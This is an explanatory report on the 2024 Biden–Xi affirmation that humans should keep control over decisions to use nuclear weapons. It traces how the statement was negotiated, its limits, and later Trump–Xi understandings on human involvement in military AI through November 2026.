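# The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons use, and how it could be extended

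## What did Biden and Xi affirm in Lima?

On November 16, 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on the sidelines of that year's Asia-Pacific summit and affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording comes from a summary of the meeting that the White House (2024) published the same day. This sentence, here called the Lima statement, was the two countries' first declaration of its kind, Reuters reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024).

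In the sentence after the nuclear one, the two leaders stressed the need to weigh the dangers carefully and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The two sentences close a short paragraph on artificial intelligence, in which the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer. The nuclear sentence is seventeen words long, and most of the document covers other subjects, such as synthetic drugs, Taiwan, trade and Russia's war in Ukraine.

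### The English and the Chinese wording

Biden and Xi signed no common text on the subject. Each government instead published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. China published its account in several forms. The main one in English is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), stamped 08:28 on November 17. The Chinese text, filed from Lima by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, follows the same order almost paragraph by paragraph. About three and a half hours after the first readout, the ministry's spokesperson added *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists what the presidents agreed on and where they differed.

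| Text | Human control of nuclear use | Prudence in military AI | AI risks and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, English | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | Yes |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, main readout, English | Same words, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed" | No | No |
| Han and Yang, Chinese | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 | No | No |
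| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview, English | Same words as the White House | Yes | Yes |

The versions hardly differ on nuclear use. From "the need" onward, the American text and China's English text match word for word, so officials had evidently agreed on the phrase. The change of verb in the main Chinese readout looks like a translator's choice. In the Chinese original, the nuclear clause comes at the end of a longer sentence about AI, and the nearest governing verb is 确认 ("affirmed"). In October 2026, the Chinese state television program text *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026) used that verb directly for the nuclear point.

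The Chinese clause is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the two sides should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but grammatically it can also mean that they should keep to the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. On the second reading, the "decision" is a policy that both countries already have, and humans control the use itself. The ministry's own English version supports the first reading, and there is no sign that either government intended the second. The ambiguity would matter mainly to someone drafting a longer agreement from the Chinese text.

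The accounts differ mainly on the companion sentence about military AI. The main Chinese readout omits it in both languages, along with the words on AI risks and safety. China still accepts both sentences, since the spokesperson's overview lists the one on military AI among the meeting's "common understandings", and Chen also says that the two presidents affirmed prudent development of military AI in Lima. But China has given the nuclear sentence more prominence.

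The sentence on nuclear weapons in each government's account doesn't contain the word AI. The surrounding paragraph connects it to AI, and other accounts made that connection explicit. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI, over the decision". Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) describes an agreement that neither nation would turn over control of its nuclear weapons to AI programs. That paraphrase turns an affirmed "need" into a promise, and it widens the subject from the decision to use nuclear weapons to control of the weapons in general. Much of what people later thought the two leaders had settled in Lima comes from paraphrases like this one.

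### What kind of commitment it is

Neither readout specifies the statement's legal status, so it must be inferred from the wording. A statement binds a state under international law when the state shows that it means to be bound. The wording here shows no such intention, because the leaders affirm and stress a need but do not undertake to do anything. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the Lima statement is a political commitment without legal force. A later president could abandon it without breaking any law, and Biden had only two months left in office when he made it.

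The text also lacks the main provisions of a typical arms agreement. It does not define "human control" or "decision". It provides for no inspections, data exchanges or other verification, and it creates no body to continue work on the subject. The White House readout calls for continued use of diplomatic and military channels but does not assign that work to any of them. VOV World, the Vietnamese broadcaster, said at the time that it was not yet clear whether further talks or action would follow.

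The verb "maintain" presupposes that humans already control the decision in both countries, so neither government had to change anything it was doing in November 2024. This made the sentence easy to affirm. It still has value because a public promise to keep human control makes that control politically harder to abandon later, though this effect depends wholly on reputation. The American side called the affirmation "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", as quoted by Free Malaysia Today.

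In the Shenzhen understanding of November 19, 2026, Xi and Biden's successor, Donald Trump, agreed more broadly that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the two leaders and Russia's Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks the same day, but set no date for it and announced no arms-control commitments.

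### Who gives the order, and over how many weapons

The human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima takes a different form in each country. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike, without the consent of Congress, the secretary of defense or any military officer. In China, the order formally comes from a committee, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes an official Chinese report from April 2026 that calls the country's nuclear command "highly centralized" and states that the forces raise their alert level on the Commission's order. The paper also sets out six alert stages that outside analysts have reconstructed. In this reconstruction, designated base commanders receive launch authority at the fourth stage but may use it only at the sixth, when the Commission's formal order arrives.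 It is unclear from the official passage whether Xi could give that order alone.

A system called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, supports these decision-makers. It consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures used to warn of an attack and carry orders to the nuclear forces. Its early-warning part detects missile launches using satellites, radars and systems that process their signals.

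A state with early warning can choose launch on warning, which means firing its weapons after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. A state might do this because missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, and it may lose them if it waits. The United States and Russia both have many silo-based missiles and sensors that would let them launch in time, and both insist that this arrangement is necessary and stabilizing.

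China appears to be acquiring the same option. Citing hundreds of new silos and a probable five early-warning satellites as of early 2025, the Pentagon infers that China intends to adopt launch on warning, under the name "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击). Training provides some evidence too. In a November 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues, who report all this, are more cautious and think China could just as well use the silos and sensors to disperse its forces and launch them quickly in a crisis, without formally changing its posture.

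China also pledges no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States makes no such pledge. It is uncertain whether China would keep its promise in a war. Chinese officials have said privately that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and the Pentagon believes Beijing would consider nuclear first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. No first use is also hard to reconcile with launch on warning, since a state that fires on a false alarm has struck first, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating. The Lima statement covers who decides to use nuclear weapons and doesn't change either country's rules about when to use them.

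Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads as of February 2026. They estimate China's at about 620, roughly a sixth as many. The Chinese figure is less certain because China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and because Kristensen and colleagues can reconcile a total above 600 with the visible forces only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. China's arsenal is also growing, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

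The two countries differ even more in readiness than in numbers. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from the missiles that would carry them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think it may have deployed a few with operational forces by January 2026, perhaps up to 34. They estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Russia took no part in the Lima statement, although it and the United States together hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads.

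### Where the sentence stops

The Lima statement is commonly understood to require a human in the loop for the decision to use nuclear weapons, meaning that a system cannot take that action until a person approves it. The statement does not mention the steps that lead up to the decision, and AI could be used in each of them. First, sensors report a launch. Someone then has to judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where its missiles are heading, which is called attack assessment. Staff summarize the situation for the leader and set out possible replies, and software that helps with this work is called decision support.

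Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to the development and operation of many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, despite the secrecy around them. The usual assumption is that the technology is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for targeting or crisis advice. Even if that is true today, nothing in the Lima sentence commits either government to keeping it that way.

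The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), reviewed the field in March 2025 and found no governance framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons. Like the Biden–Xi statement, existing initiatives dealt mostly with human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI within NC3, but the American and Chinese statement has not changed since 2024. A government could let software warn of an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and still comply with the statement's wording as long as a person gave the order.

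## How was the statement reached?

The White House publicly proposed a similar commitment about seventeen months before Lima. In a June 2023 speech, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the administration would seek a global accord barring AI programs from ever authorizing the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

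Sullivan could already raise such ideas with Beijing discreetly. In May 2023 he had begun a series of long private meetings with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, and by August 2024 they had met five times, in Vienna, Malta, Washington, Bangkok and Beijing. The two governments used these meetings to prepare summits and negotiate what the presidents would announce there, according to Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia's history of Biden's China policy (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former officials of his administration. Chivvis and Hsia warn that the officials may have portrayed themselves too favorably, so the history is better evidence for dates and topics than for how much the meetings changed Chinese views.

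### The pledge that did not come at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on November 15, 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California. The Saturday before, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the presidents would ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. This would have gone much further than what they later agreed in Lima. The nuclear part of the report had some basis. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organization, had said before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control.

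The presidents made no such pledge. On AI, they agreed only that government experts from the two countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced systems.

It is unclear whether China rejected a sentence on nuclear weapons at the Woodside summit or whether nobody had proposed one yet. Sullivan has given two accounts of how long the negotiation took. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says it took more than a year, which would mean that the two sides were already discussing the sentence at the time of the summit. In an interview broadcast by PBS, he said "nearly a year", which would place the start shortly after the summit. The longer account fits the press report better, but Sullivan may have been speaking loosely in one of the two.

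### Stalled nuclear talks and the Geneva meeting

The two governments also resumed official talks on nuclear weapons in November 2023, but these soon stalled, according to the Reuters report from Lima in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In May 2024, Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* cited a report that China had stopped taking part in arms control talks with the United States. In July, China's foreign ministry suspended the nuclear talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, as the Carnegie Endowment history recounts. American officials therefore had no working forum with China on nuclear weapons for much of the time they were seeking the sentence. They pursued it in public and in talks about AI.

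The public request came on May 2, 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of nuclear weapons, as had Britain and France. He said Washington would welcome a similar statement by China and Russia, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Dean suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which all have nuclear weapons, could adopt the norm together. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes him describing the American position narrowly: "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI."

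Twelve days later, on May 14, the two governments met in Geneva for the experts' meeting that Biden and Xi had agreed on at Woodside. It was their first official dialogue on AI. American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted an exchange of views with no joint statement, and that American restrictions on technology exports were "not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024).

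Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) nor the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, lists a defense ministry on either side. If the lists are complete, no one at the talks was directly responsible for either country's nuclear forces.

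The two readouts record little agreement, and neither mentions nuclear weapons. Both governments acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and both reaffirmed what their presidents had decided in California, according to the Chinese text. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure" and argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules.

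Americans who attended have since said that the two sides had different priorities. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four participants who said the Chinese delegation treated worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) attributes the mismatch to the choice of delegates, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. That explanation is probably too simple, because four of the six Chinese bodies on the official lists deal with technology or the economy. Sullivan, who views the meeting more favorably, concedes that it produced no significant results but credits both sides with identifying areas of risk that needed more work.

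Human control of nuclear weapons came up in Geneva, and China reportedly refused to endorse it. The evidence comes from a conference on June 24, 2024, where Chhabra said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should sign up to that. The Washington Times (2024) reported that China did not agree and had rejected such limits in Geneva. Chhabra had co-chaired the talks and was in a position to know. But the refusal appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, which does not make clear whether the Chinese officials opposed the principle, objected to a particular text or lacked the authority to answer.

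At the same conference, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell correctly predicted that China would avoid any discussion that implied limits on its growing arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, and he named AI as one of them.

### Beijing in August, Seoul in September

Sullivan made his only trip to China as national security adviser at the end of August 2024. He and Wang discussed how to carry out the commitments from Woodside, including the one on AI safety and risk, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024). In its account, China pointed to a second round of the government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Sullivan also raised AI safety and risk with Xi on August 29, according to the White House's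 *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

On the same trip he saw General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that formally gives China's nuclear orders. No other senior American official met Zhang during Biden's term. The Carnegie Endowment history lists Taiwan, the South China Sea and Chinese help for Russia as topics of their conversation, but not AI. The public record therefore shows that AI was on the agenda with China's political leaders that August, but not when the nuclear sentence was under discussion.

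Less than two weeks later, China did not endorse the principle at a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Officials from 96 countries met there on September 9 and 10. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 61 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" and 30, including China, did not. One passage of the blueprint, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, commits governments to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment".

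The Seoul document dealt with military AI in general, and China could have objected to any part of it. News coverage nonetheless treated China's decision not to endorse it as a decision about nuclear weapons. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), is typical. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* pointed out that China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the first summit in the series, in The Hague in 2023. The Seoul text was more detailed, and 29 other governments at the summit also did not endorse it.

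China didn't say which part it disliked. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the delegation had explained China's principles and that other parties had received them well. One of those principles was a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The same two adjectives appear two months later in the sentence on military AI that follows the Lima statement. This suggests that Chinese officials supplied some of the Lima language, or that American officials borrowed it to make the paragraph easier for China to accept.

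### What Sullivan said it was for

Sullivan briefed reporters in Lima just after the presidents met. Asked how urgent the danger was, he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried instead about the longer term, when two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He meant the sentence as a beginning, and said that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

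He also classified the new agreement as nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control. Arms control, as he defined it, concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers the practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He did not predict further steps and said he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

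A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused to sign the Seoul document that autumn and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for China. He answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", and did not elaborate.

He later described the agreement in somewhat grander terms. In the PBS interview he said the two countries had agreed "as a matter of policy" that they would never hand the decision to an AI, although the text only affirms a need for human control. He told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement was "a breaking of the seal", which showed that the two governments could do something together on AI. The more modest description from the day of the agreement is closer to the wording, and it also explains why the administration put so much effort into so small a promise.

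### The part played by unofficial talks

Throughout this period, experts and former officials from the two countries discussed AI in unofficial talks, known to diplomats as Track II. One well-known example is the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. These talks can help officials because participants can try out language that a government is not yet ready to propose and report informally on what the other side might accept.

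It is not known whether any of that happened with the Lima statement. Sullivan calls Track II talks on AI valuable and wants them to continue, but he doesn't credit them with any idea or phrase in the statement, and he insists that they cannot replace direct contact between governments. The documented steps toward the statement were contacts between officials, namely the meetings with Wang, the session in Geneva and the conversation with Xi. A participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could fairly say that it made the subject familiar to people close to both governments, but showing that it produced the sentence would require a draft or an official's testimony linking the two.

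### Why Beijing agreed

The explanations on record come from Americans, mostly from Sullivan, who has an interest in presenting the agreement as hard-won. They explain China's resistance better than its eventual agreement.

Sullivan gives two reasons for China's resistance. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". This matches their conduct in Geneva, where they answered American concerns about risk with complaints about export controls. He also says that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a separate Chinese deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. This second explanation is plausible, but Sullivan is its only source. Neither reason explains why China changed its position, because its suspicion of Washington and its partnership with Moscow were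 both intact in November 2024.

No American concession in return for the sentence on nuclear weapons has come to light, though there may have been one. There was a precedent at Woodside, where China agreed to help stop the trade in fentanyl ingredients and the United States lifted sanctions on a Chinese police laboratory. Former American officials told Chivvis and Hsia that their Chinese counterparts needed something in return to show their superiors. The obvious concession would have been relief from export controls, but Sullivan defended those controls in the same briefing in which he announced the agreement, and the administration kept adding tariffs and technology restrictions throughout 2024.

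The statement's narrow wording is a better-documented explanation for China's agreement. The Seoul text called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear employment, which could include much more than the order itself. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could accept it without opening its warning systems or command arrangements to foreign questions. The Lima wording also fits Campbell's forecast, since it does not address the size of China's arsenal. China had little objection to the underlying idea. Experts told GZERO Media that it had already signaled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding a direct official statement.

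The difference in wording can explain why China agreed in Lima after refusing in Seoul, but not why it said nothing in May, when Dean asked for a statement about the decision alone, or why it reportedly refused in Geneva, where Chhabra's position seems to have been just as narrow.

The timing of the presidents' meetings may explain the year's delay better than any change of mind. Former officials told Chivvis and Hsia that power in China had become so concentrated under Xi that some requests moved only when the White House raised them to the level of the presidents. They were speaking mainly of drug enforcement, but the point should apply with more force to nuclear weapons. The officials who met in Geneva probably could not have approved a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons use. Xi could, but after Woodside he did not meet Biden in person again until Lima. Sullivan also believes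 that Xi and Wang accepted in principle that AI required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans did, which would also help explain the delay.

Biden's imminent departure may have helped too. Khalid (2024), reporting for NPR, described the meeting in the context of the coming handover to Trump. Xi could have wanted to leave an example of cooperation for the next president while giving up almost nothing, or to end his dealings with Biden on good terms. No official on either side has confirmed either motive, and the only evidence for them is the date of the meeting. Xi's personal authority is a stronger explanation because it fits the whole sequence from Geneva to Lima, but it is also an inference, drawn from how the Chinese government handled other subjects.

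## What have Trump and Xi done with the pledge?

There is no public sign that Donald Trump has either reaffirmed the Lima statement with China or withdrawn it. He met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they discussed AI each time, but the known accounts do not repeat the sentence about nuclear weapons. The closest thing to a successor is the Shenzhen understanding, which concerns military action in general. Its only detailed source is a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day.

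So it is more accurate to say that the United States has ignored the pledge than that it has dropped it. A political commitment does not expire when the president who made it leaves office, but it carries less weight if the next president never mentions it. China has done slightly more to maintain the pledge, since its state television mentioned it again in October 2026.

### Trade first, then an agreement to talk

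Trade dominated the first year of Trump's second term. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the central promise was that neither country would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, especially in export controls on chips and rare earths. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives this account in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina. A month after Busan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi might meet as many as four times in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Four meetings would give the two governments far more presidential contact than Biden and Xi had before Lima, but their main purpose was to preserve a fragile trade truce.

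At talks with Trump in Beijing on May 14, 2026, Xi called for better use of political, diplomatic and military channels, according to China Daily (2026). On AI, the presidents agreed only that their governments should talk. Bessent disclosed this first, and the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed it on May 19, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Xinhua's short official report of Guo's remarks, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, delegation or list of topics for the dialogue. Biden and Xi had already agreed on much the same thing at Woodside in 2023.

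Officials had a different danger in mind this time. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, attributes part of the momentum before the summit to Mythos, an AI model with formidable hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to a limited group. She writes for DigiChina that Beijing at first treated the model as American hype or a pretext for restrictions, then began to worry that American firms could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, crisis communication and the escalation of cyberattacks, but she did not include nuclear command in that list.

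Bessent was also thinking about commercial models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he wanted to write American "best practices" and "values" into any rules and then spread them to the rest of the world, and he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead.

The Beijing summit also produced a new name for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability" (建设性战略稳定). Trump and Xi apparently meant something much broader than what nuclear specialists call "strategic stability", a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis who contributed to the same forum, reads the phrase as an attempt to redefine the long-term relationship as both countries lose interest in separating their economies. In later readouts, China uses it as a heading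 for topics from tariffs to drug enforcement.

### What the two governments published in September

The United States used its trade negotiators to prepare the AI part of the next summit. On September 20, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

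Xi's state visit to Washington ran from September 23 to 25. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list of outcomes on September 26, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each government, and the two match almost clause for clause but use different names for the technology.

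| Item | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The words "next exchange" imply that both governments counted an earlier conversation, presumably the one in New York, as part of the dialogue.

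Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", a name he introduced in social media posts complaining about the usual term. The White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Either Xi merely didn't object to the American term, or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

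The word "superintelligence" could narrow what a military agreement covers. Researchers normally reserve it for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, while the software that might sort radar signals in a warning center is often simple. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so it probably intends no such limit. But a later government could argue that an agreement on "SI" doesn't cover simpler software.

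Bessent described the incident channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has explained publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz noted, but nothing published connects it with nuclear forces. Bessent's description would plausibly cover an American model that broke into a Chinese military network. It is much less clear that it would cover a fault in a country's own warning-system software, which that country would have strong reasons to keep secret.

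Another item from the same summit relates more closely to nuclear forces. After its eight points, the Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them. This is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on contact between officials and militaries as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. The Associated Press report that included his view, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also called the Chinese statement light on details. The memorandum could one day help with a nuclear false alarm, but the published description mentions neither nuclear weapons nor AI.

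The Chinese list mentions nuclear weapons only in the point about Iran, which both presidents want to hold to its promise not to build them. The Associated Press report, which draws on both governments' statements, also mentions them only in connection with Iran.

The September summit was a good opportunity to repeat the Lima sentence. The leaders had an AI passage to put it in, and Xi had used similar language. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in his opening remarks on September 24 he called for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but a sentence that Biden had already affirmed would hardly have threatened that lead. It is unclear whether anyone proposed repeating it.

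### The Shenzhen understanding in Bessent's words

On November 10, nine days before the third summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking of AI in general and did not single out its military uses. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither pre-release testing nor human judgment.

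Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. They held hands and briefly hugged, though their disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Bessent described the understanding on November 20, in an interview with CNBC after his return. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he put it in three ways:

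- The two presidents accepted that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- They also agreed that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

He called this "very important," counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip, and insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. Reuters' summary refers to "other safeguards" besides human involvement, but the report does not identify any.

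Bessent's three versions differ in scope. One applies to any military decision by an AI, however small. The others apply only to major actions or operations, and the last covers only the moment of launch. Under that last version, a commander could approve an operation and then leave an AI to choose targets and timing for days. Bessent was answering questions on television, so the differences may be accidental. But no published official text shows which version Trump and Xi accepted.

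### What the official accounts contain

The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not contain the understanding. The full text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons. Xi's one sentence on AI urges the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). It uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and the readout presents it as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed on. "Super intelligence" (超级智能) appears only in Trump's remarks, in a list of fields for closer cooperation that also includes farm products and energy.

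No White House readout of the Shenzhen meeting has come to light. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi shared a strong interest in "SI" and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The quoted remarks do not mention military decisions. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches, presenting Xi as in favor of human control and Trump as worried about innovation.

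Nuclear weapons did come up in Shenzhen, but in the separate declaration with Vladimir Putin, which promised an undated dialogue on nuclear risks.

China does not seem to have confirmed Bessent's account since Shenzhen, but that does not prove him wrong. After Lima, China confirmed the sentence on military AI only in a supplementary overview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of November 28, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

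Perhaps Xi made his general point about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent later described the exchange in military terms. That would fit both the Chinese readout and Trump's vague account. But Bessent was specific, repeated the claim, and would have risked an embarrassing Chinese denial by making up the military part. Most likely, the presidents did agree on something about humans and military AI, but in conversation and without a negotiated text.

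### Broader than Lima, and looser

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement. Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no government has made since 1945. Bessent's wording would also cover a missile strike with conventional warheads, a naval blockade or a large drone attack, and armies already use AI in planning some operations of this kind. The understanding doesn't name nuclear strikes, but it includes them because a nuclear strike is a major military action on any sensible reading.

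But the understanding requires only that people be "involved", which is weaker than control. A person who controls a decision can block it by refusing consent, while one who is merely "involved" might only start the system, watch a screen or pass on a target list that someone else's software has drawn up. Bessent's remark that AI should not be "autonomous" narrows this gap a little, because it rules out letting the machine run entirely on its own, but it still doesn't require a human to make the final decision.

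Bessent's phrase "military decisions that SI makes" goes further in the same direction. Taken literally, it describes an AI that decides while a human takes part, whereas under the Lima statement the human decides. He probably did not intend the contrast, and it would be unfair to read an interview as closely as a legal text. But a negotiator turning the understanding into a text would still have to change that phrase.

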